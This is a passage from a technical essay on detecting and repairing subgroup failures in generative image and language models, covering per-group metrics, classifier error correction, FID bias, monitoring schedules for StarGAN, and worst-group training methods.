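Despite this disagreement, the next stage can train the language model to produce A almost every time. A common method trains the language model for high scores but penalises departures from its earlier behaviour, with a parameter $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely before, the ideal result gives A odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the model produces A 80 per cent of the time, and at $\beta = 0.5$ about 94 per cent. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about a million to one. Like guidance, this method raises odds to a power, so the language model can exaggerate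 the raters' majority even when the reward model matches their shares exactly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by *Borda count*, which depends on how often each answer would win against the alternatives and can give a different ranking from average benefit. If A is worth 1 point to each member of the 80% majority and B is worth 10 points to each member of the 20% minority, the average benefit is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B. The reward model still ranks A first, because the comparisons record which answer each rater preferred but not by how much.

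They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide spread can signal disagreement. Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, go further and infer a rater's preferences from several of that person's choices. In the 80/20 example, one earlier choice between A and B would identify a rater's group, and a reward model with that information could bring the loss for both groups close to zero.

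## Which extra measurements reveal subgroup failure, and when do they mislead?

Training losses do not record who is in each picture. Developers can get that information from an *auxiliary diagnostic*, which is any measurement they make in addition to the training losses. It usually relies on group labels, a second neural network or human judgement, all of which introduce errors. When a group is small, those errors can be larger than the failure developers are looking for.

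### Splitting the loss by group

The easiest diagnostic to compute is the per-group loss. StarGAN's reconstruction loss is an average over photographs, so developers can average it separately for each group. They need held-out photographs, because the network may have memorised its training photographs. These averages would expose the 2 per cent group whose loss stayed at 1.00 while everyone else's fell to 0.30.

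Detecting smaller gaps requires more photographs than StarGAN's usual test set provides. About 40 of its 2,000 images would come from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data. If the losses of individual photographs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the group's average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between groups could be chance. With 500 photographs from the group, the standard error falls to 0.009.

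Even a precise measurement can mislead, because the lowest attainable loss may differ between groups. Suppose the small group has a loss of 0.40 and the majority 0.30, but the lowest attainable losses are 0.38 and 0.20. The excess losses are then 0.02 for the small group and 0.10 for the majority, so the majority has more to gain from a better model even though its raw loss is lower.

Samadi and colleagues could calculate these floors exactly because they used PCA. With a neural network, developers can at least put an upper limit on a group's floor by training a specialist model on that group alone. If the specialist has a lower loss on the group than the shared model, the shared model's excess loss is at least the difference. If the specialist's loss is higher, perhaps because it was trained on only a few thousand photographs, the comparison doesn't show whether the shared model has room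 to improve.

Splitting the adversarial loss by group is less useful, because the scores come from a discriminator trained on the same unbalanced data. Suppose it gives the majority's real photographs an average score of 5 and their edited ones 3, a gap of 2. For a small group, it might give real photographs 3 and edited ones 2.5. The smaller gap could mean that the group's edits are better, or that the discriminator was trained on too few members of the group to detect flaws in the edits. This is a practical concern because Grissom and colleagues found that StyleGAN3's discriminator scored real faces differently by race.

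Developers can instead train a new discriminator once the generator is finished. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) did this for intensive-care records, training a classifier to separate real records from generated ones and testing it on held-out records. The result is an AUC, the probability that a random generated record gets a higher "generated" score than a random real one, so 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart. Like the duality gap, this replaces the training opponent with a stronger one. To compare groups fairly, the new discriminator needs the same number of examples from each, or it will again be weakest on the smallest group.

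### Counting a group with an imperfect classifier

To measure a group's share of the output, developers usually generate a batch of images and let a classifier label them. For a small group, the count can be badly wrong even if the classifier is good. Let $\rho$ be the group's true share, $s$ the probability that the classifier recognises a member, and $f$ the probability that it mistakes a non-member for a member. The expected measured share is

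$$m = s\rho + f(1-\rho)$$

With a true share of 2 per cent and a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate on both members and non-members, this gives

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068$$

or 6.8 per cent. Almost three quarters of the images that the classifier assigns to the group are mistakes. If the generator stopped producing the group altogether, the measured share would fall only to 5.0 per cent, so the group would still appear to exceed its 2 per cent share of the data.

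Solving the equation for $\rho$ gives a correction:

$$\rho = \frac{m - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.068 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this correction on real output in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. They had workers label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2 per cent of StyleGAN2's faces. A classifier that correctly classified 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men put the share at 61.0 per cent, and the correction raised this to 63.8 per cent. With a weaker classifier, the estimate was 53.2 per cent before correction and 63.6 per cent after. The reported improvement from an earlier method for making GANs fairer was 2.35 per cent, less than half the smallest relative error that Teo and colleagues found in uncorrected counts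 for the GANs.

The experiments by Teo and colleagues covered no group with a share below about 10 per cent, and the correction becomes fragile for smaller groups. In the 2 per cent example, developers who believe the false-positive rate $f$ is 4 per cent when it is really 5 get a corrected share of 3.1 per cent. If they believe it is 6 per cent, they get 0.9 per cent. To keep this source of error within half a percentage point, they would need to check the classifier on about 8,700 non-members. Teo and colleagues' confidence intervals are calculated as if both error rates were exact, so they omit this uncertainty.

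The error rates also have to apply to generated images, which may be blurrier than real ones. Teo and colleagues found that rates from real photographs were a good approximation for their models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces, using prompts that gave everyone in the picture the same race and gender, such as three Black women. FairFace, a common classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, agreed with the prompt on race for 95 to 96 per cent of faces and on gender for over 99 per cent. For DeepFace, the figures were 88 and 93 per cent. This test assumes that the generator followed its prompts, and faces from prompts that specify race and gender may be easier to classify than those from a neutral prompt. For the correction, developers would also need the two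 error rates for each group, not just an average accuracy.

Sampling error comes on top of this. With perfect labels, estimating a 2 per cent share to within half a point at 95 per cent confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

images. With the 95 per cent accurate classifier and the correction, it takes about 12,000, even if developers know the error rates exactly. It would be cheaper to have people check the images that the classifier assigns to the group. Out of 3,000 images there would be about 204, of which 57 would be real members. The classifier would have missed only about three others, so the count would come to 1.9 per cent.

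Current studies often use fewer images. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) generates 500 per prompt and labels them with FairFace. That is enough to detect a strong imbalance between men and women, but for a 2 per cent group the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, even before counting classifier errors. The paper then summarises the group shares by their straight-line distance from a reference distribution. By this measure, omitting a 2 per cent group entirely is no worse than changing an even split to 52 to 48.

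### FID for one group

To measure group quality, one can calculate FID from one group's real and generated images alone. A pretrained network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. If the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

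A group's FID is usually higher when the generator makes its faces blurred or too alike. But errors in estimating the covariances, which contain millions of numbers, also raise FID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared two sets of real photographs from the same collection, whose FID should be near zero. With 10,000 images, the estimated FID was still about 8.1.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved how quickly this bias shrinks. For $d$ features that follow a bell curve and $n$ generated images, the bias in the worst case is proportional to $d^2/n$, so half as many images means about twice the bias. A common remedy is to calculate FID at two sample sizes and extrapolate. If the bias is $a/n$, splitting $N$ images into sets of $N/3$ and $2N/3$ and taking

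$$2\,\mathrm{FID}_{2N/3} - \mathrm{FID}_{N/3}$$

cancels it exactly, since $2 \times 3a/2N = 3a/N$. Chen and colleagues also developed estimators that remove further terms. On ImageNet, one of these was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the simpler extrapolation was with 50,000.

Few subgroups have 10,000 images. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) studied generated chest X-rays for combinations of age, sex and race, some with fewer than 100 real images. They computed FID using features from a network trained on medical scans. Reducing the number of images from 600 to 50, with the same generator, raised FID by a median of 29 per cent. Extrapolating from 150 images recovered only 36 per cent of the difference from the full-sample value, because the simple $a/n$ rule fails when there are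 fewer images than features.

Using the same number of images for every group does not make their FID scores comparable either. In *CompDiff*, groups withheld from training scored about 13 per cent better than well-represented ones, and the difference remained at equal sample sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a rare group's real images may be less varied and therefore easier to match. They conclude that one can compare different models on the same group but should not read differences between groups as differences in quality. *FairGen* (2026), another method for medical images, nevertheless uses the variance of FID between groups as its measure of fairness, so its low variance might partly reflect which groups are easy to match.

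Even comparing models on one group can mislead. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the size of FID's bias depends on the generator, so the model with the lower score may simply have the smaller bias. The comparison also depends on the choice of features. CompDiff had the lowest average distance in all 16 withheld groups with the medical features, but in only 12 with Inception's. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that software libraries resize images differently, which can change FID greatly.

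Comparing a group's score with the score real images would get is a useful precaution. *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated tissue images, uses the same sample size for each measured comparison and its reference. For a group of faces, developers could calculate the distance between two random sets of its real photographs, and then between one of those sets and an equally large generated set. The first distance serves the same purpose as the floor in an excess loss.

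Another option is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced. It uses a similarity function $k$ on the same features:

$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are different real images and $y$ and $y'$ different generated ones. It has an unbiased estimator, and when Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the number of X-rays to 50, KID did not drift. But a single estimate can still be far off. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, considered KID too variable to be reliable even with about 1,000 images per class.

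### Precision, recall and coverage

FID rises both when generated images look wrong and when they lack variety, whereas precision and recall measure these two problems separately. In the most common version, each real image is surrounded by a sphere in feature space that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one sphere built the same way around the generated images. *Coverage*, a variant of recall, is the fraction of spheres around real images that contain at least one generated image.

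These details can reverse a comparison between models. On the full set of chest X-rays, RoentGen-v2 had higher recall than CompDiff (48 against 39 per cent) but lower coverage (8 against 14 per cent). Unlike coverage, recall can be misleadingly high when a generator's images are widely scattered, because the spheres around them are large and can take in many real images that none of the generated ones closely resemble.

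Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics on simple artificial data where the right answer was clear. Every metric failed many of the tests. Three of the results bear directly on small groups:

- When nine of ten clusters gradually lost their share of the generated data, only three of the six diversity metrics responded correctly. Coverage did, but ordinary recall did not. A few generated points are enough to put a whole cluster inside the spheres, so recall can stay high while a group's share collapses.
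- When real and generated data differed completely in one feature but matched in many others, every metric failed. A generator that changes only skin tone could cause a similar problem.
- All the metrics depended on the number of real examples, many of them even at around 10,000.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. They acknowledge the objection that their data are unrealistic, but argue that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This seems a fair warning, but their tests had strict pass marks, and they accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful. The safest way to use these metrics is to follow one group through training with the same real photographs, features and sample size throughout, because a fall in recall is then informative even if its absolute level is not.

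### Training a classifier on the generated images

Another way to test generated images is to use them as training data. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) proposes two scores. *GAN-train* is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones. It falls if the generated images are unrealistic, lack variety or have the wrong labels. *GAN-test* is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones. It depends on realism but not on variety, so a generator that repeated one good picture per class would score well.

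"How good is my GAN?" compared two GANs on CIFAR-100 that had the same FID, 15.6. It measured GAN-train, the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on generated ones. GAN-train was 45.0 per cent for SNGAN and 26.7 per cent for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, while a classifier trained on real images reached 69.4 per cent. Five raters preferred SNGAN's image in 230 of 500 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

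Ravuri and Vinyals applied GAN-train to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and measured accuracy for each class. A classifier trained on real images was 73.1 per cent accurate overall. One trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, was 42.7 per cent accurate. For six classes, including red fox and strawberry, the generated images worked slightly better than real ones. For four others (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), accuracy was zero. Nobody had reported these failures before, and the GAN's good overall FID did not reveal them. VQ-VAE-2, a model without a discriminator, had a much worse FID (38.05 against 11.78) but a higher accuracy, 54.8 per cent, and no class at zero.

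Newer generators have narrowed the gap. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.2 per cent accuracy with images from a diffusion model. That average could still include classes the model renders badly, so the comparison by class is still needed.

The score misses some failures, several of which Ravuri and Vinyals point out. A generator that memorised its training set would score as well as real data. So could one that produced good images part of the time and meaningless noise otherwise, if the classifier learned to ignore the noise. A classifier also needs only the features relevant to its task. If StarGAN lightened every dark-skinned face when making the hair blond, a hair-colour classifier trained on the edits might still do well on real photographs. To detect the lightening, developers would have to test the classifier separately on dark-skinned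 people with blond hair, who may be rare in the test set, or measure skin tone directly.

Real test images are often scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues' intensive-care study divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and generated extra patients to test classifiers on the small groups. For 72 to 84 per cent of the groups, the generated patients gave a more accurate estimate of performance than a small real test set did. Using this method to audit the generator itself would be circular, because a generator that misrepresents a group would also misrepresent it in the test cases.

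Generated data that meets a fairness criterion can still produce an unfair model. *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) showed this with TabFairGAN, a Wasserstein GAN for tabular data whose generator is penalized when the proportion of positive outcomes differs between groups. The generated data had nearly equal proportions, but a classifier trained on it still gave the groups unequal proportions of positive predictions on real data. At very high penalties, the generator collapsed to the most common outcome.

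One possible reason is that the groups may still differ in other ways in the real data, even if their outcomes are equal in the generated data. If a classifier learns that long employment predicts a positive outcome, and one group has had shorter careers on average, the same rule will produce unequal results. So developers who train a classifier on generated data need to test it on real people, by group.

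### A fixed panel of photographs

No metric measures every way an edited face can go wrong. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues for looking at images directly, partly because FID depends on software versions, and gives the example of generated faces with misshapen or unequal pupils. During training, the most informative way to do this is to choose photographs from every group in advance and save the model's edits of them at each checkpoint. Any change between checkpoints then comes from the model, not from a different choice of faces.

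A panel shows the original and the edit side by side, so it can reveal failures that StarGAN's three losses miss, such as lighter skin or a change of apparent ethnicity. Developers can also measure such changes, for instance by comparing the brightness of the cheeks before and after. Brightness is a crude measure of skin tone because it also depends on lighting, but both pictures should have the same lighting.

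Small panels can miss occasional failures. If 5 per cent of a group's edits go wrong, a panel of 20 photographs has a 36 per cent chance of showing no failures, and a panel of 60 has a 5 per cent chance. A panel also can't measure each group's share of the output when a model generates faces from random numbers. If developers keep adjusting the model until the panel looks right, they need a second set of photographs to check whether the improvement extends beyond the panel.

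### Human raters

Raters can judge realism and identity in ways that automatic metrics cannot, but they have their own preferences. Familiarity with the faces, which differed between the groups in Khan and Mahmoud's study, could bias ratings in either direction. Raters may notice artefacts more easily in a well-known face, but they may also still recognise a famous person after a poor edit.

The best protection is to repeat the test with real photographs of the same groups, as Maluleke and colleagues did, preferably with the same raters. A study would need about 1,500 independent comparisons of each kind to reliably detect a preference that is 5 points stronger among generated faces than among real ones. To control for familiarity, researchers can use photographs of people who are not famous, or ask raters whether they recognise each face and compare groups using only the faces they don't.

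Expert ratings can also disagree with the metrics. In *CompDiff*, two radiologists rated X-rays of withheld groups without knowing which model had made them. The CompDiff model's average FID was 1.2 points better than that of another model, FairDiffusion, whose FID was about 1.1 points better than RoentGen-v2's. Although these gaps were similar, the radiologists rated CompDiff and FairDiffusion only 0.04 points apart on a five-point scale of realism, but rated FairDiffusion 1.8 points above RoentGen-v2.

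### Groups that nobody labelled

The methods so far require someone to name the group first. A simple way to widen the search is to combine existing labels. CelebA's 40 attributes form 780 pairs, some of which will define small groups such as bald people with eyeglasses. But testing 780 pairs at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 39 false alarms even if the model had no problems.

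Developers without labels can cluster real and generated images together by their features and look for clusters with few generated images. Suppose they cluster 10,000 of each, and one cluster contains 100 real images and 60 generated ones. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one cluster in 500. Someone then has to work out what the real images in that cluster have in common, which may be a group of people but may just as well be a type of background.

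The averaged discriminator scores that Lee and colleagues recorded are another way to find images that the generator rarely produces. They take almost no extra computation to collect during training, but they depend on which features the discriminator has learned. For language models, POLCA groups tokens by how their losses change.

An audit that finds no disparity is weak evidence that none exists. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit can also mean that the audit looked at the wrong features or that the group was too small. They tested an audit procedure for medical classifiers on artificial data with disparities they had built in. The step meant to identify the cause of each disparity was right in all 144 cases when the researchers told it which features stood in for group membership. When they gave it the wrong features, it identified none of the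 48 disparities that came from the classifier, and it gave no warning. The study concerned classifiers, but clustering faces by features that do not represent skin tone could fail in the same way.

### Reporting the choices behind a result

Because so many choices affect these measurements, two honest audits of the same model can disagree. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had it write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. They used four kinds of prompt and generated 200 texts per group with each, or 3,200 in all.

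The rate for the worst-affected group was 6.5 per cent in descriptions of job applicants, 23 per cent in stories, 13 per cent in reports of workplace incidents and 4 per cent in personnel memos. An audit that flagged any rate above 5 per cent would have flagged every group if it used stories and none if it used memos. The memo rate comes from only 8 of 200 texts, so it isn't clearly different from 5 per cent. The gap between memos and stories is far too large to be chance, but it may partly be a real difference in how the model writes stories rather than a measurement problem.

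Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every claim about a generative model's fairness should come with a *Fairness Card*. Its eight required fields cover:

1. the model and the system around it
2. the intended use
3. the harms under consideration
4. the groups and combinations of groups
5. the evaluation protocol, including prompts, sampling settings, random seeds, number of samples and treatment of refusals
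6. the metrics and pass marks
7. any mitigations and their costs
8. plans for monitoring after release

For an image generator, the fifth field would include the truncation or guidance setting.

The main objection is that such cards could become a formality or make a poor test seem authoritative. The paper concedes that developers could still choose flattering prompts, and that the cards standardise disclosure rather than fairness. Disclosure would still make it possible to repeat an audit with other prompts. It would also have helped with the GAN face studies, whose results are hard to compare because they differ in training time and in how they treat unclear faces.

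### A monitoring schedule for StarGAN

Developers who train StarGAN on CelebA first need to choose which groups to track and label enough photographs of each. A group that makes up 2 per cent of CelebA has only about 4,000 photographs. Holding back 1,000 for testing would remove a quarter of the group's training data, so it is better to collect 1,000 test photographs elsewhere, with similar framing and lighting. Half can be used for routine checks and the other half to test whether apparent problems are real.

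For group share, the developers need to measure how often an edit changes a person's apparent group. A separate classifier can label each face before and after the edit, with its error rate on the originals as the baseline. If it correctly labels 95 per cent of a group's original photographs but only 88 per cent of the edited ones, the edits have probably changed some people's apparent group, though artefacts that confuse the classifier could also cause the drop.

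The schedule below uses StarGAN's five default labels as requests. One pass through CelebA takes about 12,500 steps, and training lasts 20 passes.

| When | What to log | How many samples | When to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | The seven training losses and the edits of a fixed panel | 60 photographs per group, each with all five requests | A loss diverges, or one group's edits show obvious artefacts at two checks in a row |
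| After every pass | By group: reconstruction loss, classification loss from a separate classifier, changes of apparent group, and change in skin brightness | 500 photographs per group, each with all five requests | A group gets worse for two passes while the others improve, or the classifier recognises its edited faces at least 5 points less often than the originals |
| After passes 5, 10, 15 and 20 | By group: KID, coverage and the AUC of a newly trained discriminator | 500 real and 500 edited photographs per group | A group's score worsens by more than the usual difference between training runs |
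| Before release | Human ratings, and the accuracy on real photographs of a classifier trained on edited ones, by group | 1,500 comparisons of edited faces and 1,500 of real ones, plus the reserved photographs | Raters' preference between groups is clearly stronger for edited faces than for real ones, or the classifier fails one group |

These thresholds are starting points, since nobody has tested them on StarGAN. With 500 photographs, a drop of 5 points is about three standard errors, but twenty passes, two groups and five requests make 200 checks of each measurement. At the 5 per cent level, about ten of those would raise a false alarm. After an alarm, the developers should therefore first repeat the measurement on the reserved photographs and look at the edits themselves. If the problem is still there, they should stop the run and keep the checkpoint.

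Thresholds from one project may not suit another. When Roy and colleagues tested an alarm for changes in fairness over time, its errors depended much more on which simulated set of patients they used than on the disease. Two or three short runs with different random seeds would show how much StarGAN's group results normally vary.

Regular checks also help developers choose which checkpoint to keep. Ibrahim and colleagues evaluated their X-ray generators at 24 points during training and selected the checkpoint with the lowest FID among those that met minimum standards for showing the requested age, sex and race. In one run of 30,000 steps, FID was best at step 8,500, at 90, and had worsened to 150 by the final checkpoint.

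For StarGAN, the most important check comes after the tenth pass, just before the learning rate starts falling to zero. If one group is still clearly behind, the developers should stop training at that point.

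## Does training on group results repair the failure?

Once developers have results for each group, they can keep the checkpoint that works best for the worst-off group, change the mix of training data, or change the loss that training minimises. Changing the loss is the most thorough option because it removes the average, which can hide a small group's poor results.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

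Ordinary training minimises the average $\sum_k \pi_k L_k(\theta)$. Worst-group training minimises the highest of the per-group losses instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

The shares $\pi_k$ no longer appear, so a group with a 2 per cent share counts as much as one with a 98 per cent share. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses after every step, and trains on the weighted sum of the losses.

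Worst-group training can substantially increase the loss for everyone else. In the one-parameter example from Bachoc and colleagues, where the best value is 0 for the 98 per cent majority and $c$ for the minority, it settles at $c/2$ instead of $0.02c$. Both groups then have the same loss. The minority's loss falls by 74 per cent, but the average loss becomes nearly 13 times as high.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes controlling the worst group's loss to prevent a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser makes more errors on a minority accent, more people with that accent stop using it, and the next version trains on fewer of their recordings. In a simulation with two equally large groups, chance differences in accuracy were enough to start the loop, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained.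 The paper links this aim to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group.

Their method needs no group labels. It minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the examples within a fixed chi-squared distance of the data. They proved that a distance of $(1/\pi - 1)^2$ is enough to cover any group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. For a 2 per cent group, that distance is 2,401, which is large enough to let all the weight fall on the hardest 1 in every 2,400 examples. In a face collection, those could easily be blurred or mislabelled photographs.

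*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that training a large network on the loss of its worst group can have no effect, even with labelled groups. The researchers trained a classifier to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The network learned to classify practically every training photograph correctly. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so the highest group loss and the average loss were both near their minimum. On new photographs, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1 per cent whether the network was trained on the highest group loss or the average loss.

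The remedy was stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a heavy penalty on large parameters, and separately tried stopping early:

| Regularisation | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst group's accuracy, ordinary training | Worst group's accuracy, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
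| Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Heavy penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy. It helped only when combined with worst-group training, and the combination lowered average accuracy by two or three points. On a collection of bird photographs, however, worst-group training raised the worst group's accuracy from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent under standard settings, without extra regularisation.

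A diffusion model's loss has a floor above zero, so its per-group losses don't all vanish and worst-group training still has a signal to use. Memorisation is still a danger when the group is tiny. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies the method to lung scans in which one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has five training examples. Other recent uses define groups without demographics. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they have had, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training problems by difficulty.

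### Hard groups and neglected groups

The lowest attainable loss can differ between groups, so the group with the highest loss may not have the most room to improve. Worst-group training may then concentrate on a group that is already close to its lowest attainable loss.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. When they used the worst topic's raw loss, training focused almost entirely on topics that are inherently hard to predict, such as long news stories. They therefore subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on that topic, which they got from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The estimates can all be off by the same amount without changing which topic comes out worst.

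The training data was 10 per cent restaurant and business reviews and 90 per cent news. On reviews alone, *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, was 32 for a model trained only on reviews and 43 for one trained on the mixture in the ordinary way. Worst-group training with the floors subtracted lowered the figure of 43 by 5.5 points, half of the difference between the two models.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to choose training data. They trained a small reference model, then applied worst-group training to a second small model, using its excess loss over the reference. Each domain's average weight during the second run became its share of the data for a large model. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, a public text collection with 22 domains, the new mixture lowered the loss in every domain, including those whose share had been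 cut. The share of biomedical articles from PubMed Central, for instance, fell from 10.7 to 0.5 per cent, while that of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent.

So helping the worst group doesn't always harm the others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that what a model learns from varied web pages carries over to other domains. It is unclear whether groups of people would share benefits in this way. The weights were also not unique, because a larger pair of small models favoured a different collection of web text.

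### Min-max fine-tuning of image and text models

Vérine and colleagues applied worst-group training, which they call min-max, to the diffusion and language models whose results for men and women differed. For the diffusion models, each training step worked as follows:

1. Calculate the average denoising loss for each sex at each noise level in the batch.
2. Update a running average of each of these losses, with a weight of 0.9 on the old value and 0.1 on the new one.
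3. At each noise level, select the sex with the higher running average.
4. Change the parameters to reduce only the selected losses.

The running average stops the selection from flipping with random variation between batches. The procedure selects a group separately at each noise level because different groups can be worse off at different levels. Language models have no noise levels, so the procedure selects one sex per batch.

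The comparison method was a reweighted loss, which multiplies each group's loss by its target share divided by its share of the training data. The results below are for generated faces with men and women in the same proportions as in the data. Lower FID is better, and the other figures are percentages:

| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women | Overall FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
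| VP, original | 95.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 2.33 |
| VP, reweighted | 94.9 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 2.44 |
| VP, min-max | 96.8 | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 2.75 |
| VE, original | 95.9 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 83.4 | 2.49 |
| VE, reweighted | 94.6 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 2.55 |
| VE, min-max | 96.9 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 2.81 |

Min-max training nearly closed the gaps in both models. In the VP model, recall fell by 5.1 points for men and 1.1 for women, so coverage of women did not improve. In the VE model, recall rose for both sexes, and more for women. FID got worse in both models, both overall and for each sex.

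The reweighted VP model's recall for women was 3.4 points higher than the min-max model's, so someone who cared about coverage of women rather than equality would have chosen it. This result is hard to attribute to the weights, because women are 56 per cent of the data and reweighting would have reduced their photographs' influence if the target was an even split. The extra training may have helped on its own, but the comparison includes no model that received the same extra training with the ordinary loss.

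For biographies, min-max training reduced the gap between the sexes in both precision and recall for all four language models, but usually only slightly. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had the best result. Its recall for women rose from 65.6 to 69.4 per cent while recall for men stayed at 77, although precision fell slightly for both. In the larger Llama model, the precision gap fell from 25.4 to 22.3 points. Reweighting narrowed seven of the eight gaps, so the two methods performed about equally well. Vérine and colleagues say the cost of fine-tuning language models was one limit on what they could achieve.

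The procedure compares raw losses, so Oren and colleagues' objection applies to it. If photographs of women are more varied and have a higher minimum achievable loss, the algorithm will keep selecting them even when the model has nothing left to learn from them.

### The hardest group sets the limit

Vérine and colleagues also proved that equal treatment has a price. Let $d_k^*$ be group $k$'s divergence in the best model that one could assemble by taking the best available version of each group separately. If a model has the right group shares, and its groups' divergences differ by at most $\delta$, then its overall divergence satisfies

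$$d \ge \max_k d_k^* - \delta$$

The overall divergence is an average of the groups' divergences, so when these are within $\delta$ of each other, the overall divergence can't be more than $\delta$ below the worst group's. The worst group's divergence, in turn, can't be lower than the best value attainable for the hardest group.

Suppose that the best attainable divergence is 0.50 for a 2 per cent group and 0.10 for everyone else. A model that achieved both would have a total divergence of 0.108. Requiring the two groups' divergences to be exactly equal would raise the total to at least 0.50, making 98 per cent of the output much worse without helping the small group.

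Vérine and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to work on the worst group. Worst-group training doesn't require equality, but it doesn't protect the majority either. Once the small group is stuck at 0.50, the objective has the same value whether everyone else is at 0.10 or 0.49. Keeping some weight on the average loss would make 0.10 the better result.

### Matching every real photograph

GANs need a different remedy, because a generator that never produces a group gets little information about it from the discriminator. In *Inclusive GAN*, Yu added a term that starts from the real photographs:

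$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_i \lVert F(G(z_i)) - F(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a real photograph, the $z_i$ are a large pool of random inputs, and $F$ converts an image to features that reflect how similar two images look to people. The algorithm finds the generated face closest to each real one, then trains the generator to bring it closer. A group that the generator has left out now has a large loss, and the gradient pushes the generator towards producing that group. A further term does the same for blends of two matched inputs.

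Yu applied this to StyleGAN2 with 30,000 CelebA photographs, first matching all of them and then only those of one chosen group. Measured against validation photographs, the results in per cent were:

| What the added term matches | Recall, eyeglasses | Precision, eyeglasses | Recall, bald | Precision, bald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain StyleGAN2) | 58.9 | 70.4 | 42.4 | 75.0 |
| All photographs | 70.8 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
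| Only the group in question | 89.2 | 91.9 | 81.0 | 71.8 |

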